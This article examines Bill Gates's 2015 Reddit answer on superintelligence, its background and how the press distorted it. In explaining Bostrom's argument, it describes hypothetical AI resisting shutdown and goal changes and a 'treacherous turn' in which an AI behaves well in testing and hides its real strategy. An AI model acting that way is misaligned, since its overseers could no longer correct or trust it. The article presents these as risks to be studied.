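# Bill Gates's 2015 Reddit answer on superintelligence: what he said, its context and how it was reported

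## The public warnings about AI in 2014 and early 2015

On 28 January 2015 Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on the website Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He was answering written questions from the public in an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) session. In the same five-sentence answer he wrote that he agreed with Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

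The Reddit user beastcoin had asked how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Even a very strong chess program does not qualify, because it beats people in only one domain. An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to recover would not be one.

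The Fiscal Times (2015), which reported Gates's answer on the day he gave it, traced Musk's concerns to Bostrom's work.

### The argument of Bostrom's book

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Miles Brundage wrote in a review of the book that long-term risk from AI had until then been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. The book was dense but became a *Times* best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said one of his aims was to make people take seriously the existential risk that might come with success in AI research.

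The argument starts from the claim that machines may exceed human intelligence, perhaps quickly. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good described how this could happen. A machine better than people at designing machines could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same again. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. It remains a conjecture, and the rest of the argument does not depend on when it might happen.

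Bostrom held that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, a claim he had already named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He asked the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine could be highly intelligent without seeing that a cruel or pointless goal was wrong. He argued that even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty for understanding them. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and he noted that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings might be far from easy in practice.

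The book illustrates the difficulty with a machine told to make people smile. As an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts the example, the programmers may imagine the machine telling jokes, but it could get the same result more reliably by paralysing people's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile. It would do this because its instruction left out most of what its makers meant, not out of malice.

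Bostrom next claimed that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. He called this instrumental convergence and credited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with pioneering papers on it. A machine that continues to exist can keep working on its goal, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if nobody designed it to value survival. The smile machine, for example, produces no smiles once it is switched off. A machine also has a reason to stop people from altering its goal, since it would then no longer pursue the old one. It has a reason to acquire energy, raw materials and computing power because they help with nearly any task. In an interview for Oxford University Press, his publisher, Bostrom said that a superintelligent agent at large could presumably foresee an attempt to switch it off and take precautions.

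From these premises he concluded that people must solve the problem of control before they build a superintelligence. Engineers ordinarily build something, test it and fix what goes wrong. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, explained why he distrusted that approach here. He imagined a period in which AI becomes safer as it improves. Smarter cars crash less often, and a promising general AI behaves better and better in a closed test environment. Researchers conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they release it. But a weak machine may behave well only because it has no better way of reaching its goal. "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous," he wrote, and he called this reversal the treacherous turn. The smile machine would tell jokes for as long as jokes were its best method. If it worked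 out the other method while people could still stop it, it would have a reason to hide the discovery.

The case for solving the whole problem in advance depends heavily on this last step. If dangerous faults reliably showed up in weak systems, engineers could find and fix them as they do with other machines.

### The warnings of Hawking and Musk

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI before the book appeared. On 1 May 2014 The Independent, a British newspaper, published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, they wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

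They began with nearer dangers, autonomous weapons and economic dislocation, and then turned to machines that could outwit financial markets and political leaders. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that there was little serious research on the question outside a few non-profit institutes. They named four, including Bostrom's and the Future of Life Institute, which was Tegmark's own.

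The same four authors listed the recent achievements that had impressed them: self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the telephone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, each of which handled one kind of task. Earlier in 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for $400 million, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was predicting that machines would learn "basic language abilities" by the end of the decade, according to Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. As late as 2017 Gates wrote in another Reddit session that computers could not yet read a textbook and pass a test on it, according to the World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017). Hawking and Bostrom were therefore arguing about future systems, and a reader in 2014 could not test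 their claims against any existing machine.

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter within weeks of its British release. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second message he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both messages, dated 3 August 2014. Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* (2014) dates the first to 2 August, a difference that time zones would explain.

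Musk's best-known remark came on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and what he thought of it. In the transcript printed in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, the key sentence begins "If I had to guess" and ends "our biggest existential threat is, it's probably that", where "that" is AI. Live Science has "If I were to guess", but the transcripts agree from "our biggest existential threat is" onwards, and all of them include both the guess and the "probably". News coverage soon dropped both qualifications. Live Science's headline described AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat", and by December the BBC was reporting that Musk had warned that AI "is" that threat.

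Musk then said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, and went on to compare AI research to summoning a demon in the belief that one can control it. Live Science reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the actor Ashton Kutcher had put $40 million into Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain. It also reported that Musk had told the broadcaster CNBC he wanted to "keep an eye" on what was going on.

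Musk went further in November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that a comment under his name on the website Edge put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he had written it but said he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder.

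Hawking returned to the subject in an interview the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014. He had the motor neurone disease ALS and spoke through a computer, and he was answering a question about its new software, which learned his habits and suggested the next word. He said such primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was close to Good's. Such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also gave the milder view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a "decently long time". The BBC's text left out the words "But I think", which open Hawking's sentence about the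 end of the human race in the version carried by Rappler, a Philippine news site.

Musk held a Reddit AMA at the start of January 2015, three weeks before Gates's. Newcomb (2015) reported on 6 January, in *Elon Musk Reveals He Likes Robots and Whiskey*, that it took place hours before a scheduled SpaceX launch. According to Business Insider's *ELON MUSK: Robots Aren't Going To Kill Us All ... Just Yet*, one user asked whether the technological singularity, the point at which machines become cleverer than people, was just "hype". "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned," Musk replied, and he asked for much more work on AI safety. This public answer is hard to reconcile with his deleted comment, which gave a timeframe of five years.

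### The open letter and Musk's donation

By then Musk had been, or was about to go, among the people who were trying to organise such work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit organisation, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. Musk attended, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Out of the conference came an open letter, which Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced for the institute on 11 January. (The institute's web page for the letter now carries the date 28 October 2015, which cannot be the date of release.)

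Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a short, calm letter. It notes that AI research is making steady progress and lists successes in "component tasks" such as speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. It recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not ask for a ban, a pause or new regulation. An attached document gave examples of research worth doing, and CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, described its scope as the technical, legal and economic challenges of the field. The letter mentions disciplines from economics and philosophy to computer security and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended.

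The letter's strongest term for what might go wrong is "pitfalls", and the words "superintelligence", "existential", "extinction" and "risk" do not occur in it. Its tone is milder than that of the Independent article of May 2014, although it repeats part of that article almost word for word. Both state that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence" and then express the hope of ending disease and poverty. The article immediately goes on to warn that AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter recommends research on how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

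Some press coverage was more alarming than the open letter itself. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he said it was decades away.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 people had signed the letter by the day of its release. It had nearly 7,000 signatures when the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and later more than 8,000. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, the three founders of DeepMind, association president Tom Dietterich, and three leading researchers on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and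 Yann LeCun. Researchers could sign the letter without accepting any part of Bostrom's argument, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many experts shared the fears of Hawking or Musk.

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement carried by Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. Most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest was for related research in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER. The institute later chose 37 projects. They included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

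The institute's page lists Eric Horvitz and Christopher Bishop, two senior people from Microsoft's research division, among the letter's prominent signatories, but not Gates. The list includes fewer than a hundred of the thousands who signed, so his absence does not prove that he never signed, though it would be odd for the institute to leave out someone so famous. In April, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Gates had called the new research programme that followed from the letter "absolutely fantastic".

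## What Gates wrote, and what he meant by it

The session on 28 January was Gates's third AMA in three years. He answered about 30 of the more than 5,000 questions and comments, and the traffic overloaded Reddit's servers at least twice, according to Presstalks' *Bill Gates's 'Ask Me Anything'* (2015). 5G Technology World, which wrongly dated the session to 29 January, reported 14,569 comments, probably including those posted after he left.

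Gates had come mainly to talk about philanthropy, and he used the session to publicise the annual letter he wrote with his wife Melinda. In it, they bet that life in poor countries would improve more in the next 15 years than in any earlier period. He described a plant that turns sewage into drinking water, and he called research into immortality "pretty egocentric" while people still died of malaria and tuberculosis. Other users asked about Bitcoin, his pets and *Star Trek*. The Fiscal Times listed AI among the recurring themes.

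### The question and the five sentences

The Reddit user beastcoin asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether full end-to-end encryption of all internet activity could protect people from it. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, and beastcoin reasoned that "the more the machines can't know, the better". Quartz and Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) pointed out that Gates ignored the encryption question.

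Gates began, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He had been asked how much of an existential threat it posed, but he didn't say how much, and he neither repeated nor rejected the phrase "existential threat". Someone who sees a one per cent chance of extinction could write this sentence, and so could someone who expects a serious disaster that humanity will survive.

His second sentence begins a two-stage forecast. "First the machines will do a lot of jobs for us", he wrote, adding that at this point they will "not be super intelligent". About a year earlier, at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, he had already said that software was increasingly replacing labour, "whether it be for drivers or waiters or nurses", according to Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans* (2015).

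The third sentence is the only optimistic one: "That should be positive if we manage it well." "That" refers to machines doing jobs. Gates did not write that superintelligence would be positive if people managed it well, though he may have thought so.

He wrote that in the second stage, a few decades later, the intelligence will be "strong enough to be a concern". He based this concern only on the strength of the intelligence and did not mention the machine's goals. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that high intelligence is dangerous only when combined with the wrong goals.

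In the last sentence he wrote "I agree with Elon Musk and some others on this", and added that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned". He did not say how much of Musk's view "this" covered, but the safest reading is that he agreed superintelligence was something to worry about. He cannot have meant everything Musk had said, because Musk, in a deleted comment of November 2014, had put serious danger five or ten years away, and Gates had just put it decades away. Gates also did not mention the regulatory oversight that Musk had said he was inclined to favour. He named none of the "others" and none of the people who were not concerned.

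### The interview with Steven Levy

Gates had discussed the same subject at more length in an interview published a week before. "Bill Gates on Mobile Banking, Connecting the World and AI", by the journalist Steven Levy, appeared in the online technology magazine Backchannel on 21 January. Levy asked Gates where he stood in the debate over whether AI threatened society, or even human survival.

Gates called it "definitely important to worry about" and separated two threats. The first was labour substitution, meaning machines doing work that people were paid to do. He thought it might happen fast enough to force changes in work policies and to affect the creation of new jobs that suit humans in particular, the kind that give people a "sense of purpose and worth". He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years, but thought it could be within 20 to 30. The second, longer-term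 threat was "so-called strong AI", which he described as AI that controls resources and has goals "somehow conflicting with the goals of human systems". (Philosophers often use "strong AI" for a machine that really has a mind. Gates's description concerns power and goals, and a machine could fit it without being conscious.)

In the Reddit answer, Gates keeps these two threats in the same order but drops the conflict of goals. He had called the first a threat on 21 January, but on 28 January he wrote that it "should be positive" if people managed it well. His later remarks suggest that he held both views at once. In March he told Ina Fried of the technology site Re/code that labour substitution ought to be solvable because it amounted to "an embarrassment of riches", though its speed raised interesting questions. In June he told the Financial Times that the workers most at risk were those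 with a high-school education or less. He called the loss of manufacturing jobs good because it made things cheaper, but he expected that a country with poor education would have to subsidise almost any new jobs for some of its people. Climateer Investing's *Follow-up--Q&A With Bill Gates* (2015) reproduces that exchange. He seems to have thought that machines would make society richer and that the difficulty was what would happen to the people they replaced.

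Gates told Levy that both threats were "very worthy of study and time". He said he was "certainly not in the camp" of those who wanted to stop AI or slow it down. He then placed himself "more in the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in what he called the Google camp. In the Reddit answer, he said he was in the concerned camp but didn't mention that he opposed slowing AI down.

### The comparison with Bill Joy

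Joy is an odd person to group with someone who did not want to slow anything down. Joy co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, and he had earlier written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction, but someone he respected was now describing them as a near-term possibility.

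His essay covered robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines pose a danger that earlier weapons did not, because they can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas a single self-copying robot can become many and get out of control. He also feared that small groups and even individuals could use the new technologies to cause mass destruction. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to need only knowledge.

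Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in an article on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, IATP). His precedent was the United States government's decision to give up biological weapons. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the new technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

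Gates was closer to Kurzweil than to Joy on the remedy. The comparison makes sense if he was sorting people by how seriously they took the danger rather than by what they wanted to do about it. His wording supports this reading, since he rejected a halt and then began the next sentence with "But". He did not explain what the Google camp believed. He may have been thinking of Kurzweil, who had worked at Google since 2012, but this isn't clear from the interview.

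### His other answers about AI

*All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, Emerj's catalogue of his statements, says Gates made only one small mention of AI in the January session, but he discussed it in at least three other answers and was relaxed or enthusiastic in all of them.

One user asked what technology would look like in 2045. Gates expected more progress in the next 30 years than ever before. Within ten years, he wrote, "vision and speech understanding and translation will be very good", and robots would be able to do mechanical tasks such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient. Once robots could see and move easily, people would use them "very extensively".

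In the same answer he said he was working with Microsoft on a project called the Personal Agent. It would "remember everything", help its user find things again and help choose what deserved attention. He thought it inefficient that people had to find and open separate applications, each showing them what was new, and he wanted one agent to work across all their devices. *What is Microsoft's "personal agent," and what is Bill Gates doing* (2015), a PCWorld report that CIO carried the same day, could not establish whether he meant a new product or a better version of Cortana, Microsoft's existing assistant. A Microsoft spokeswoman had no immediate comment.

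He also wrote that if he were starting again he "would probably be a researcher on AI". When he founded Microsoft, he had worried about missing the chance to do basic work in the field. Although he was concerned about superintelligence, he was helping to build an AI product. All of this is hard to reconcile with the remark in 5G Technology World that he "doesn't recommend" AI.

Another user asked whether programming was still a sensible career for non-experts, given that automation and AI would probably replace lower-level programmers. Gates replied, "It is safe for now!", in the exchange quoted in Silicon UK's *Bill Gates*. He added that programming was fun, made people think more logically and would always be useful to understand. The Fiscal Times took the reply as a sign that he thought dangerous superintelligence was a long way off. He did think so, but this answer is weak evidence for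 it because the question was about jobs, which belong to his first stage.

### When he expected the danger

Gates did not give a year for superintelligence in these statements. Combining them implies a rough one, but the calculation below is an inference that he did not make himself.

"A few decades" probably means 20 to 30 years, but it is less clear when to start counting. In the session, Gates expected robots to master seeing and moving within about ten years, after which people would use them extensively. If that is when machines "do a lot of jobs", the first stage begins around 2025, and adding 20 to 30 years gives 2045 to 2055.

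The Levy interview leads to later dates. In it, Gates said that labour substitution could become a dramatic problem in the next 20 to 30 years, or 2035 to 2045. Adding 20 years to the earlier date and 30 to the later one gives a range of 2055 to 2075.

The first range fits the Reddit answer better. There, Gates counted "a few decades" from the time when machines do many jobs, and they could do many jobs for years before the effect on employment became dramatic. But he was writing quickly in a public chat, and "a few decades" is too vague to support any single date. Under either range, he was not predicting danger in the 2020s or 2030s.

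Gates had earlier suggested that human-level AI was even further away. In May 2013 an audience member on an Australian television programme asked him whether AI would ever surpass the human mind. He replied that matching human judgement across many areas would take a long time, and that people would have to deal with climate change and other problems first. According to Emerj, he added that it would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". Kurzweil's usual date for human-level AI was 2029, so taken literally, five times as long would mean about 2093. The remark was a quip and probably shows only that he thought Kurzweil far too optimistic. In June 2015, when the editor of the Financial Times asked for an assurance that a robot takeover was some time away, Gates answered that robots "will be benign for quite some time".

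### The conversation with Musk in China

Gates gave the fullest account of his reasons two months after the Reddit session. On 29 March 2015, Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed him and Musk over breakfast at the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference in Hainan, China.

Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. He wanted people to put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI. Gates then said that he took the risk as seriously as Musk did and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

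His own argument started from the human brain. He said evolution has given people "a general purpose learning algorithm", but the brain is "an extremely slow computer" with very little memory. It can pass information to other brains only through speech, which he called "this funny mouth thing". Each new person also has to start from nothing, without even knowing how to walk. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More with Baidu's CEO* (2015) prints the longest version of the passage.

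A computer chip is faster than a human brain and can have far more memory, and one machine can copy what it has learned straight to another. Gates concluded that once somebody wrote the learning algorithm as software, the machine would be superhuman "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". It might pass the human level so quickly that nobody noticed. It could then read everything on the internet, and so, he said, "we've essentially been building the content base for the superintelligence".

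That remark is the closest he came to addressing beastcoin's question about encryption. Encryption can hide private messages, but any machine that could read would still have access to the books, articles and discussions that people publish on the open web.

Good and Hawking described machines reaching superintelligence by repeatedly redesigning themselves, but the machine Gates described would not need to improve itself, because its hardware would give it an advantage from the first day. His argument rests on two assumptions that he did not defend. The first is that human learning comes down to a single algorithm that somebody could discover more or less at once. It might instead consist of many separate abilities that researchers reproduce one at a time over decades. The second is that computers will already be powerful enough to run the algorithm well when it is discovered. If the first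 version ran slowly, people would have time to study a machine at or below their own level.

The suddenness is consistent with the "few decades" of the Reddit answer, because machines could move quickly beyond human ability even after a long wait for the algorithm. If he was right about that step, it would be risky to put off work on safety until machines reached the human level, since they might stay there only briefly. He did not draw this conclusion in the published passages, but it would explain his impatience with people who dismissed the problem. Tegmark reported that he asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?", which is a stronger version of the last sentence of the Reddit answer.

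At the same event Gates praised China for paying for more basic research, "whether it's in medicine or computer science". He was responding to China Brain, Li's proposal for the state, and the army in particular, to help make China a world leader in AI, according to the South China Morning Post. Despite his concern about superintelligence, Gates did not object, which fits what he had told Levy about not slowing down.

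### Probability, mechanism, policy and money

Gates gave no probability that superintelligence would do harm, either in the Reddit answer or in the other conversations. It is therefore unclear from his words whether he thought a catastrophe was likely or only possible enough to deserve attention.

The Reddit answer also doesn't describe how an intelligent machine would cause a disaster. At Boao, Gates did explain how a machine might become far more capable than people, and in the Levy interview he mentioned control of resources and conflicting goals, but he did not explain why the goals would conflict. Bostrom's book, which he recommended, offers an explanation, though his praise for the book doesn't show that he accepted every step of its argument.

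Gates also doesn't propose a policy in the answer. He calls for good management only of the period when machines take over jobs. He recommended study to Levy and ruled out a slowdown. He told Fried that he would be "very interested to spend time with people who think they know" how to avoid the problem of greater-than-human intelligence, which suggests that he did not think he had a solution in March 2015.

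Finally, Gates committed no money, whereas Musk had committed some less than two weeks earlier. In the passage that Business Insider quoted from the Re/code interview, Gates mentioned Musk's gift and one by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz to Stanford University as signs of "serious efforts" to find out whether people could avoid the danger, but he did not mention giving any money himself.

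## How the press reported the answer, and who disagreed

Technology sites reported the answer on the day Gates gave it, and most printed it whole because it was short. Engadget, in *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, and VentureBeat printed all five sentences on 28 January, and Quartz did on the 29th. The Independent followed on the 30th with Griffin's (2015) *Artificial intelligence will become strong and threaten us, says Bill Gates*. All four kept "a few decades" in the quotation, but none put it in the headline, so someone who read only the headlines would have learned that Gates was worried but not that he thought the danger was decades away.

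### "Joining" Musk and Hawking

Reports usually presented Gates as joining a group. Quartz's headline had him "joins" Musk and Hawking in saying that AI is "scary", though that was Quartz's word. Griffin's subheading also had him joining the two men. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* had him joining Hawking, and Crowe (2015), writing for The Robot Report, opened by saying that Gates agreed with both. Gates had named only Musk. Hawking may well have been one of the "some others" in his answer, but reporters supplied the name.

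Gates's answer was only five sentences long, so many reporters filled out their articles with earlier remarks by Musk and Hawking. His mild wording therefore appeared next to Musk's comparison of AI to a demon and Hawking's warning that it could end the human race. Some writers pointed out the difference. TechRadar called Gates's stance "somewhat more measured" than Hawking's, and Quartz described Musk as more outspoken and dramatic.

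The coverage also made Gates's view look newer than it was. Engadget wrote that "now" Gates was getting into the mix, but it also cited the previous week's Backchannel interview, in which he had already sided with Musk, and reported from it that he did not want to slow AI down. Quartz, VentureBeat and Griffin did not mention the interview, so their readers could easily have assumed that agreeing with Musk meant wanting to restrain the technology.

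Several reports balanced the warning with Gates's enthusiasm for AI products. Quartz described the Personal Agent, and Griffin put it in the second half of the headline. MacSurfer's *Bill Gates is worried about artificial intelligence too*, a report from the technology site CNET, opened with a warning to humanity to beware of AI in the coming decades "before it's too late". The timescale was Gates's, but he hadn't set a deadline. Further down, the report included the question of whether there was a need to worry, with the answer "Of course not". It ended with his reassurance to programmers.

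Headlines became stronger over the following week. On 3 February, the headline of an article by Reed (2015) called Gates the "latest brilliant person to warn artificial intelligence could kill us all". Reed quoted only the first four of the answer's five sentences. None of the five mentions killing.

### Words that Gates did not write

Some writers gave Gates opinions that his answer does not contain. VentureBeat wrote that he had explained that AI would eventually pose an "existential threat", a phrase that came from beastcoin's question.

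Other writers said Gates had predicted a loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human wishes in ways people cannot stop or correct. Darcy (2015), in *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity ‘Should Be Concerned’ About This*, wrote that Gates "said he was frightened" that AI could "grow out of hand". Walton (2015), in *Bill Gates Expresses Concern Over Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Gates believed humans were in danger of losing control of their own creation. On Reddit, Gates said only that the intelligence will be strong enough to be a concern. Loss of control is a reasonable guess at what concerned him, since he had told Levy about AI that controls resources and has conflicting goals. But Darcy did not cite that interview, and presented the guess as something Gates had said on Reddit.

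The worst case is Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats*. It prints a five-sentence quotation, the same length as the real answer, but only the first three sentences are Gates's. The fourth is "I think we should be very careful about artificial intelligence." The fifth begins "If I were to guess like what our biggest existential threat is" and ends by saying that it is probably AI.

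Those two sentences are Musk's, from his appearance at MIT in October 2014. The Week, a British magazine, printed his remark in its own report on Gates. Its version of the first sentence is identical, and its second differs only in beginning "If I had to guess at what". Live Science's transcript has "were to guess", as the quoted sentence does. The stray "like" also suggests that the words were spoken, because people seldom type it in a written answer.

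To make room, Latin Post dropped two sentences that Gates did write, his statement that machines doing jobs "should be positive if we manage it well" and his agreement with Musk. Gates had left open how large the threat was, but in the false quotation he ranks it first among all threats to humanity. The headline is based entirely on Musk's words.

Latin Post's writer probably worked from CNET's text and never looked at Reddit. Quartz, VentureBeat, Griffin and The Week all print the answer without a comma after "First" or around "though". CNET adds three commas, and the same three appear in Latin Post's version, in Reed's and in Darcy's, which credits CNET. Latin Post also shares CNET's descriptions of Cortana as a "machine intelligence" and of Microsoft as the world's largest maker of software. CNET did not print the Musk sentences, however, so the writer must have found them elsewhere and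 mistakenly run the two men's words together.

The opposite mistake appears in a university course. Daniel Weld, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, put Musk's line about summoning the demon on a lecture slide and credited it to Bill Gates. The mistake was easy to make once the press had grouped Gates with Musk. In *Beneficial AI*, Weld was sceptical of the subject and told students that an intelligence explosion was a "dangerous distraction from real issues".

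### Eric Horvitz and Microsoft Research

Reporters also noticed an apparent disagreement inside Microsoft. Eric Horvitz, director of the company's research lab in Redmond, had just received the Feigenbaum Prize for his work on AI. In a video about the award, he mentioned concerns that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligences and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." HuffPost UK's headline paired "Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat" with "Bill Gates Says It Is". VentureBeat reported that, in a blog post, Horvitz had placed doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

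The Week dated Horvitz's remarks to a few days before the Reddit session, and IT Pro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* presented them as a reply to Hawking and Musk, so he was not answering Gates. In the quoted sentences he made a forecast about one danger and added that people would be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems. He did not say that AI was no threat, but The Week reported that he believed AI did not present "any great risks", and then called Gates's view "contradictory".

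Horvitz set out his position more fully later in the year in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, written with Thomas Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They doubted that a machine could set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. They argued that this runs counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. For some learning and reasoning problems, these requirements grow so quickly with the problem's size that a cleverer program gains little. They conceded that nobody had formally studied the possibility of such an explosion, and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

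They wanted most attention to go to five nearer risks. The first was ordinary programming errors, which are harder to rule out in systems that learn from data. The second was cyberattacks, such as tampering with the data a system learns from. The third, which they named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, was that a system might follow an instruction too literally, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible and it drives at 125 miles an hour. The fourth was the handover of control between machine and human, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing. The last was the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth, which is close to Gates's worry about labour substitution.

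Dietterich had made the same point to the press in March. In *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, Stauth (2015) reported Dietterich's view that the most realistic dangers were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks.

In his Reddit answer, Gates had tied his concern to how intelligent the machines would become. Dietterich and Horvitz argued that a system in charge of weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". If they were right, the first of Gates's two stages, when machines do many jobs without being superintelligent, could be more dangerous than he suggested.

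But they did not dismiss the second stage. They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk "very small and far in the future", and they called for deeper study of superintelligence. Gates also wanted the subject studied. In March he spoke approvingly of Horvitz's gift to Stanford, which suggests he did not count Horvitz among the people who failed to see a problem.

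"Contradicted" was therefore too strong. Horvitz predicted that people would keep control, while Gates said he was concerned but did not predict the outcome. Someone can hold both views, just as a homeowner who does not expect a fire may still buy insurance. But Horvitz sounded sure that things would turn out well, and Gates expressed no such confidence in early 2015.

### The objection that Gates was not an expert

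Reed ended his article by writing that "three of the smartest people alive today" now thought AI a major danger, and suggested it might be wise to take them seriously. None of the three was an AI researcher, and Popular Science objected for that reason. It welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and asked why anyone should let "random, unsupported comments" outweigh the views of the people who built AI systems.

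The magazine had put questions to four such people. Yann LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio led a machine-learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix had founded Vicarious, in which Musk had invested. The writer said he had chosen them for their experience with machine learning, not for their opinions. He had contacted them for a forthcoming print article, so he had not asked them to respond to what Gates wrote.

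Popular Science's print article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, appeared in the March issue. In it, George said the field was "a long way away from building anything that could be a concern". The magazine paraphrased LeCun as saying that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence irrelevant for the foreseeable future. Bengio said people in his field worried about "fear-mongering". He feared it would confuse the public and put off students and investors, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might attack researchers.

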